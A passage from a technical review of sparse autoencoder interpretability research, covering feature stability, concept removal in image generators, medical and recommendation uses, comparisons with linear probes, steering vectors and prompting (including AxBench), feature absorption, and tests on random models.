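Long before SAEs, vision researchers extracted concepts from image models using methods such as clustering and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which rebuilds data from components that can only be added together. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with SAEs. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE reproduced about 90 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 67 and 55 per cent for two forms of NMF. But retraining the same SAE on the same data, with only the random starting point changed, produced a very different set of features.

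They measured this by pairing each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the directions agreed as closely as possible overall:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here *n* is the number of features, π is the pairing and every direction has length 1, so identical SAEs score 1. The TopK SAE scored 0.54 over four runs, and both forms of NMF scored about 0.93. Fel and colleagues took a score near 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive and the rest are new. But the average could also be near 0.5 if every feature had changed to some extent. Either way, a researcher who names a feature in one SAE may not find it in the next.

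Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, whereas an ordinary SAE lets the direction point anywhere. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the researchers grouped them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres. A relaxed version, which lets each direction move a short distance from its average, scored 0.93 for stability and reproduced almost as much of the variation as the TopK SAE.

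Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects each, drawn from a known set, and tested whether each kind of object got its own feature. On DINOv2, the relaxed version was 94 per cent accurate, against 81 per cent for the TopK SAE and 83 per cent for the best form of NMF. The TopK SAE therefore had no advantage over NMF, the older method, on this test.

The improvement in stability may be less impressive than it looks. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced it to the way archetypal SAEs are initialised and to the measure itself. This is plausible because the pseudocode that Fel and colleagues published starts each feature at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order, so runs that use the same centres also start with the same features. Agreement between such runs is weak evidence that the features are real.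 The collage result is stronger evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on comparing runs.

Li tested what instability means for editing an encoder. He trained five ordinary SAEs in each of three settings, on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP. He removed a feature, separately removed its closest match in another SAE, and compared the effects on the encoder's final output. He counted the two features as equivalent if their effects differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 per cent of the pairs passed, depending on the setting, and none passed when he shuffled the matches. Many features therefore recur with much the same function, but an engineer can't assume that any particular one will. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, so the proportions might be different for larger SAEs. Researchers have found similar instability in language models.

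### Removing a concept from an image generator

Companies that offer image generators may need to stop them from producing pornography or copying a living artist's style. Retraining the model without the offending pictures is expensive. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, instead placed an SAE inside Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps.

They trained one SAE for styles and another for objects, using activations from all the steps. To find the features for a concept, they compared pictures with and without it and gave each feature *i* a score:

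$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \frac{\mu_i(\text{with})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{with})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{without})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{without})}$$

Here μ is the feature's average strength, and each fraction is the feature's share of the total activity of all features. A high score means the feature is much more prominent when the concept is present. Cywiński and Deja selected about two features per object on average. Whenever a selected feature was more active than usual during generation, they multiplied its strength by a negative number, which pushed the picture away from the concept.

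They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. An automatic classifier checks whether the unwanted concept has gone, whether the other concepts of the same kind remain, and whether concepts of the other kind remain. The average of these three percentages gives the overall score. Cywiński and Deja compared SAeUron with nine existing methods, including these four:

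| Method | How it works | Removing styles | Removing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Suppresses SAE features | 97.9 | 83.7 |
| ESD | Fine-tunes the generator | 91.2 | 64.1 |
| SalUn | Fine-tunes selected weights | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| CA | Fine-tunes the generator | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| SPM | Adds small blocking layers | 79.2 | 81.2 |

SAeUron was the best of the ten methods at removing styles and second to SalUn at removing objects. Its main weakness with objects was that removing one also damaged styles. The classifier then recognised the requested style in only 77 per cent of pictures, compared with nearly 100 per cent for SalUn. However, SAeUron needed less than a tenth of SalUn's memory and slowed generation by only about 10 per cent. It also held up better than its rivals when the researchers removed six styles in succession or used prompts designed to bring a removed concept back.

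This is one of the best results for SAEs on a practical task, because the nine competitors were serious methods built for the same purpose. However, the SAEs had trained on pictures of the benchmark's own styles and objects, and the method was less accurate on concepts missing from that training data. The comparison also did not include a steering vector, which would have used the same labelled pictures without an SAE.

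The benchmark's removal score also counts a ruined picture as a success if the classifier no longer recognises the object. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found this to be a real problem when using SAeUron to remove horses. Strong suppression severely damaged the image, and weak suppression left parts of the horse. The same happened with *SAEmnesia* (2025), an earlier method from Cassano's group that uses labels during training because SAeUron can spread one concept over several features. The 2026 paper found that suppression produced activations unlike any the generator normally computes.

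They kept the SAE but used it only to find the horse. Their method marks every patch where a horse feature is unusually active and replaces its activation with one from elsewhere in the same picture. Every activation then comes from the generator itself, and the suppression strength needs no tuning. The method scored up to 95.3 per cent on removing objects, 3.8 points better than the previous best SAE method and about level with SalUn's result in Cywiński and Deja's comparison. SAE features were therefore better at detecting a concept than at controlling it. But a linear probe might detect horses just as well, since the labelled pictures used to choose the features could also train a probe.

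A filter of this kind works only while it is attached, so anyone with a copy of the generator could remove it. *PEAK* (2026) instead uses SAE features to guide permanent changes to the generator's weights. These changes weaken the features for the unwanted concept while limiting the effect on other features.

### Medical images

Doctors have more reason than most users to ask why a model reached its answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the output of large medical vision models, which represent each scan as a long list of numbers. The SAEs reproduced up to 94 per cent of the variation in those numbers. Using only ten features per image, the researchers recovered up to 87.8 per cent of the original performance on practical tasks.

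Ten named features are few enough for a radiologist to read, which is an advantage over more than a thousand unnamed numbers. Using them loses at least 12 per cent of the performance, since the best result kept 87.8 per cent. A hospital that wanted only the most accurate prediction would do better to keep the full representation.

The features also worked as a search tool. A language model described what each feature responded to. Wesp and colleagues used these descriptions to find images that matched a request in clinical language, without training on examples of such requests. They found that searching for similar images by their sparse features preserved the images' meaning. These uses depend on readable features, so a probe for a single disease would not replace them. A model trained on scans and their written reports might replace them, because it could compare a request with an image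 directly.

### Recommendations

Recommendation systems are another case where users often can't give instructions in words. Many rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. Such a model may not process text at all, so a listener can't tell it to play less jazz.

*From Knots to Knobs* (2026) describes adding controls to one family of recommendation models. These models compress a person's history into a short vector and then expand it into recommendations, and the researchers inserted an SAE between the two steps. They found that most of the SAE's features had a single clear meaning, although the model had learned only from people's interactions with items. They then matched features to known concepts and adjusted the features' strengths to push the recommendations in a chosen direction. A music service could in principle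 use such a feature to let listeners control how much jazz it recommends.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) applied the same idea to models that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. The features again had recognisable meanings, and changing them altered the recommendations accordingly. Both papers present research prototypes, and neither reports results from a live service. An engineer who already had genre labels could also make a steering vector without an SAE, using the difference between the average activations of jazz fans and other listeners. An SAE would be more useful for finding tastes that the service had no label for. A trial with real users could show whether people want to adjust them.

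## Do they beat simpler methods when the target is known?

Many of the biology and vision studies never compared SAEs with a linear probe or a steering vector. Language model researchers have made that comparison many times on known-target tasks, where the concept to detect or change is chosen in advance. Google DeepMind's team relied on several of these results when it stepped back from SAE research. Defenders of SAEs have since replied that the tests used the wrong features.

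### Why a linear probe starts ahead

An SAE computes its features from an activation, so the features can't hold any information about a text that the activation lacks, and they usually hold less. A linear probe's score for an activation *x* is a weighted sum of its entries, *w · x*. Since *x* is the SAE's copy plus a remainder *e* that the SAE fails to reproduce, the score splits into three terms:

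$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

A probe trained on all the SAE's features can match the first two terms by giving each feature the weight $w \cdot d_i$. It has no access to *e*, so it misses any information about the concept that *e* contains, and a probe limited to a few features misses more.

The linear probe also learns from labels, whereas an SAE's directions are fixed before anyone names the concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters by testing both on artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 score (the mix of precision and recall that InterPLM also used) of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. The labels were the features themselves, so the mismatch that a commenter on Google DeepMind's March post had suspected,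 between human concepts and the model's own, can't explain this gap.

SAEs could still beat simpler methods in two ways. Their encoder is nonlinear, so it might expose a concept that no weighted sum of the raw activations can separate. And when examples are few or misleading, a probe limited to meaningful features might be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the data, as Google DeepMind's team had expected.

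### The 113-dataset study

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for conditions in which this second advantage would appear. They collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether ChatGPT wrote a passage. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and kept the last token's activation at layer 20. They repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

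Each SAE probe was a classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual kind of linear probe) and a small neural network.

Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, the researchers picked one method for each dataset by its score on validation data and only then measured it on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidate methods and compared the average test scores.

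With plenty of balanced data, the engineer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. It can fall because the method that does best on the validation data may not do best on the test data. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

| Condition | What changed | How they compared | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
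| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent of examples positive | Quiver with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight test sets altered, for example by translation | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The study dropped the quiver for the last two conditions because the validation data would have misled the engineer. In the harder conditions with the quiver, the engineer picked SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, so these probes often looked competitive, but they didn't raise the average.

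In one of the failures on shifted data, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations. The score fell because the feature did not respond to the French words at all. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English words. Some SAE features do carry over between languages, such as Templeton's Golden Gate Bridge feature, but an engineer would have to check each one.

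Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant features caused the drop in scores on shifted data. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top feature raised the score in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

SAEs did best on CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many of them wrongly. One SAE feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and was often right when it did. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the single feature beat a 128-feature SAE probe, which in turn easily beat logistic regression. But all three were about equally accurate on the full test, so the single feature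 must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled sentences. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, once the researchers looked at where it disagreed with the labels.

Two further findings suggest the problem went beyond one bad set of SAEs. Across eight SAE designs released over about 14 months, probes using the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Probes also did better with SAEs that had more active features per token, which suggests that sparsity itself removes useful information. Like Marks at Anthropic, the researchers accepted that even perfect features might help a probe only a little.

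### When SAE probes seem to win

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. The Anthropic team had summarised each text by taking each feature's highest strength on any token, and had done the same with each entry of the raw activations. This suits features, because a high strength on any token means the concept probably occurs in the text. The maximum of a raw entry provides little information, because a single entry has no such meaning.

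A better baseline learns which tokens matter:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation of token *t*, *v* is an ordinary probe direction, and *q* sets the weight of each token. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, letting the SAE probes use every token raised this to 19.6 per cent, but letting the baseline do the same cut it to 8.7 per cent.

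Other positive results are harder to dismiss. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes beat a baseline on safety-relevant datasets. Their probes used every feature in the SAE, sometimes recording only whether each was on or off, but their baseline used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, warns against attributing the disagreement to this difference alone, because the two studies also chose features differently and used different classifiers. On this reading, both results can be correct, and an engineer would need to test the exact combination they planned to use.

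### AxBench

The best-known comparison, Stanford's *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), also covers steering. *AxBench* tested SAEs and a range of other methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, so every concept had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it.

For each concept, a language model wrote 72 passages that expressed it, and the team added 72 that did not. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so a full training set cost under a cent. The detection test, scored by AUROC, also included passages that used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognise words.

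In the steering test, each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (*c*), whether it addressed the instruction (*i*) and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. One that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best steering strength from 14 options and another five to measure the result. These are the averages over the four layers:

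| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to rate the text, or tells the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
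| SAE, feature chosen by its description | Uses the Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen from examples | Uses the feature that best separates the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Fits a direction to the training passages | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Counts words in the text | 0.914 | – |

The two SAE rows show that bad descriptions caused most of the SAE's failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the training passages to choose features, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which was still below the linear probe's score and about the same as the score from counting words. They acknowledged that automated descriptions often capture individual words and miss broader ideas.

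Poor descriptions don't explain the steering result as easily, because choosing features from examples instead made steering slightly worse. But the result is less one-sided than the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", suggests. SAEs steered better than linear probes and several other methods trained on labels. Difference in means had a higher average score than SAEs but beat them on only about 59 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half. Prompting and fine-tuning, the two everyday methods, did much better than almost all the methods that edit activations.

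### Removing knowledge

An older negative result concerned unlearning, which means making a model lose knowledge or an ability. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove a language model's knowledge of biological weapons by holding the related SAE features at fixed values. Kantamneni and colleagues report that this worked worse than the baselines.

They also cite a success on a narrower task, stopping a model from using regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) when it writes code. Karvonen and colleagues found that switching off SAE features did this better than the baselines when there was little labelled data. SAeUron later did well at removing styles from an image generator. A notation or a style may be easier to isolate than knowledge about weapons, which is spread over many topics that also have harmless uses.

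### Choosing features by their effect

The main reply to AxBench is that its steering tests used the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next. The usual feature descriptions cover only what a feature responds to.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up to high strength, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". Turning up a feature in a later layer produced fluent sentences about hair, though the words that activated it seemed unrelated. Few features scored highly both for responding to the input and for influencing the output, and those that influenced the output were mostly in the last third of the model's layers.

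To find output features, Arad and colleagues first multiplied each feature's direction by the weights the model uses to choose its next token. This gave the 20 tokens the feature should promote. They then turned the feature up strongly while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. If that token has rank *r* in a vocabulary of size *V* and probability *p*, the output score is the increase in

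$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

caused by turning the feature up. The test takes a single pass through the model and needs no labelled examples. When the researchers repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, features with an output score of at least 0.1 did much better than the SAE features in the original test:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
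| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, reported by AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, reported by AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, reported by AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, reported by AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected features look competitive with ReFT-r1, but the comparison is unreliable. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench's reported score appeared before Arad and colleagues selected any features. They had used different instructions and a different language model as the judge, but copied the other methods' scores from the AxBench paper. Those methods might have improved as much with the same changes.

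The selected average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test. In a separate experiment on the same family of models, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of features. This is fine for a researcher who wants some features that steer well. But someone who needs to control a particular concept may find its feature was removed, whereas they can write a prompt for any concept.

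### The 90-SAE study

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that are easier to interpret are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with automated interpretation and steering with AxBench's procedure.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The coefficient was 0.298, which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear link among those with hundreds of active features per token.

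The researchers then proposed a new rule for selecting features. They turned up one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(\text{with the feature turned up}) - C_k(\text{normal}), \qquad C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the probabilities of the *k* likeliest tokens. They favoured features that caused large changes in either direction, tried several groups of these and kept the group that steered best for each SAE. The average steering scores were:

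| Selection rule | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that the new rule improved on the output score by 52.52 per cent, but the scores in the table imply gains of 41, 37 and 13 per cent, or about 30 per cent on average. The larger figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. Compared with no selection, the new rule raised scores by about 128 per cent on average and the output score raised them by about 75 per cent, a gap of roughly 52 points. Choosing the best group by its steering results may also have inflated the new rule's scores. The gain still shows that feature selection matters, but the highest score, 0.399, is far below what prompting achieved in AxBench on a different set of concepts.

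The paper's other main finding is that interpretability no longer predicts usefulness after selection, but the coefficient behind it (−0.07) compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not with its final steering score. An SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, which biases the measure against them. The result therefore shows that interpretability is a poor guide to how much selection will help, but the more interpretable SAEs may still steer better after selection.

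### Can SAEs beat the simple baselines after all?

The most direct reply to AxBench is *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (May 2026). Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's feature descriptions with human-written labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sport, through Gemma 2 9B and matched SAE features to the tags users had given the posts. They then dropped features with very low output scores and kept up to 50 of the best matches.

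On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better. The method did poorly on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, so its success may depend on the model or the SAEs.

LoRA's score came from AxBench's own concepts, and a tag such as "baseball" may be easier to work into an answer than a typical Neuronpedia description. Prompting also did better with the tags, which supports this explanation. But the tags helped SAEs more than they helped prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, so better labels probably helped too. Jørgensen and Hansen also presented choosing a separate steering strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen one for each concept.

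In one of their examples of a good score, the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French with an alcohol feature turned up. It answered correctly, then advised the user to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5 out of 2. The judge also made mistakes. When an ornithology feature led the model to describe Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird", the judge gave it no credit for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen called steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and thought it more useful for checking what a feature does than for controlling a product.

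The case for SAEs is stronger when they are compared with ordinary steering vectors. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combined many features at once, because an SAE often splits one concept among several similar features. Existing methods rank features by how differently they respond to good and bad examples, and can miss some of these similar features. The paper's method added features whose directions were close to those of the top-ranked ones, with less weight for those further away.

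They tested four SAE methods with this addition on three tasks: making text more positive or negative, making it less toxic, and handling conflicts between a model's learned knowledge and the text it is given. On Llama 2 7B, all four beat a plain difference-in-means vector on every task. On sentiment, the best succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the plain vector and 38 per cent without steering. On Gemma 2 2B, all four beat the plain vector on sentiment and toxicity but fell just short on knowledge conflicts, where the best scored 60.1 per cent and the plain vector 60.3.

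Most of this advantage existed before the new selection rule, which usually added only a point or two. The SAE methods and the plain vector used the same kind of contrasting examples, so the comparison is fairer than one that copies scores from another paper. However, it didn't include prompting or fine-tuning. A person also can't inspect a combination of a hundred or more features as easily as a single named concept.

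### Personal data at Rakuten

The best practical result for SAE probes comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes a system that detects personal information, for example in customers' messages, for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. This seems to be the exception that Google DeepMind's December essay mentioned in a footnote.

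The detectors had to learn from synthetic data and then work on real data. According to Goodfire, SAE probes handled this shift much better than other probes. Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment and the shifted data in the 113-dataset study showed the opposite. One plausible reason for Goodfire's result is that ordinary probes pick up quirks in synthetic messages that SAE probes partly ignore, which is the advantage Kantamneni's team had looked for. The SAE probes also did best on noisy or non-English text.

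Goodfire also reports that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than having a language model check each text, with comparable accuracy. Any kind of probe would provide most of that saving, because probes reuse activations that a model has already computed, so the case for using SAEs depends on how SAE probes compare with other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it has an interest in the result, but it tested the method on a real customer's problem, which few of the academic studies did.

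### What still stands in late 2026

The finding that SAE probes have no general advantage in classification has held up. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that SAE features and raw activations had the same average score, 92.21, on eight sets of texts. A slower method, which finds the best sparse combination of features for each text separately, scored 92.38. This suggests that some of what SAEs lose comes from their quick, one-step encoder, although the difference is tiny. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) still uses the 113 datasets as a benchmark, comparing a new way of finding features with six kinds of SAE.

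Rakuten's detector is a counterexample to the broader claim that SAE probes always generalise worse to new kinds of data. Anyone building a classifier that must work on unfamiliar data has a reason to try both kinds of probe, provided they have some realistic examples to test them on. The replies to AxBench mostly concern adding a concept to a model's answers, so they neither overturn the unlearning result nor give it much support.

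AxBench found that SAEs were worse than difference in means for steering, but that result now looks too dependent on which features it used. Its finding that SAEs were worse than prompting still stands, and Jørgensen and Hansen accept it. The steering studies all used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the gap between prompting and SAEs may be wider in larger models. In AxBench, prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, while the SAE's stayed at about 0.16.

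## Are the features really in the model?

Researchers also disagree about whether SAE features belong to the model or whether the SAE's training partly creates them. The results on known-target tasks don't settle this, because a method can perform worse than a linear probe and still describe a model correctly. If training creates the features, an auditor can learn little from a feature's name about what the model computes, and an SAE that started from different random numbers might have produced different features.

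### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad feature often breaks up into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one of the Gemma Scope SAEs had separate features for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". This split does little harm, because a person can easily recognise both features and treat them as one.

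Feature absorption is more troublesome. The same researchers found a feature that seemed to respond to any word starting with "s", but it did not activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" did, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". That component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much. Switching off the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component first, switching the feature off had little effect.

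The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the model adds them together when it reads "short". An SAE with one feature for each concept needs both at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. Another SAE might have a "short" feature that points halfway between the two directions. That feature alone can reproduce the sum exactly at a strength of √2, or about 1.4. This SAE has a lower penalty, so training favours it, even though its "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short".

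Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption using artificial data. An SAE recovered four independent concepts perfectly, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

In this case the method has clearly shaped the result. A linear probe confirms that the model represents "starts with S", but nobody has shown that it represents "starts with S, except for 'short'". A deception feature could have similar exceptions, and in those cases an auditor would see only that the feature was inactive.

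### SAEs trained on random models

If an SAE finds meaningful features in a model that has learned nothing, those features can't be evidence of learning. Bricken and colleagues had found little beyond single-word features in a one-layer model with shuffled weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (The transformer is the standard design for language models.) They replaced the models' weights with random numbers in several ways, sometimes keeping the learned vectors for individual tokens. As a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the model received no information about which word it was.

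They then used automated interpretation to score 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The control scored close to chance.

A network with random weights can still pass on information about its input. The word "often" enters it as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for "often" that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

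The trained models' features did differ from those of the random models, but the average score did not show it. This undermines the score as proof that an SAE has found something the model learned. The result doesn't suggest that a random model would contain anything as abstract as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### Same data, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They then paired each of the roughly 32,000 features in one SAE with a feature in the other, much as Fel and colleagues did with vision SAEs. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity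 of at least 0.7 in each pairing, where 1 means an identical direction.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were. Comparing more SAEs increased the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but the other SAE had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. SAEs with the older ReLU design agreed with each other more often than TopK SAEs did. Archetypal SAEs are an attempt to solve the same problem in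 vision models.

The features that fail to reappear across training runs are mostly the less important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or related meanings.

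As a group, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A surveyor can describe any point in a field using axes that run north and east, or equally well using axes turned by 30 degrees. Different SAEs may likewise learn different directions within a region that the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. Their SAEs reliably recovered 80 ordinary features but not another 20 that all lay in a single plane. If the same thing happens in real models, the region is part of the model, but the particular features found within it depend on the SAE.

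Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones, which interpretability scores had failed to do. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many feature descriptions still scored well.

More training data makes features more reproducible, but in Gerasimov's main setting about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the larger run on several benchmarks, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore recommends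 reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

A feature's effect on the model can also depend on the SAE it comes from. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word. Deleting these features significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, which is good evidence that the directions affect the model's output. But the results differed between families of SAEs on the same model. Deleting a feature from one family could suppress the word, while the model recovered the word almost immediately when the feature came from another. The researchers suspect this is due to differences in how the SAEs were trained.

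### Partly random SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, tests in two ways whether an SAE with high scores has found real features. In the first test, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The researchers gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct average number of active ones.

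They tested TopK, JumpReLU and two newer designs. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of activations, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered 3.

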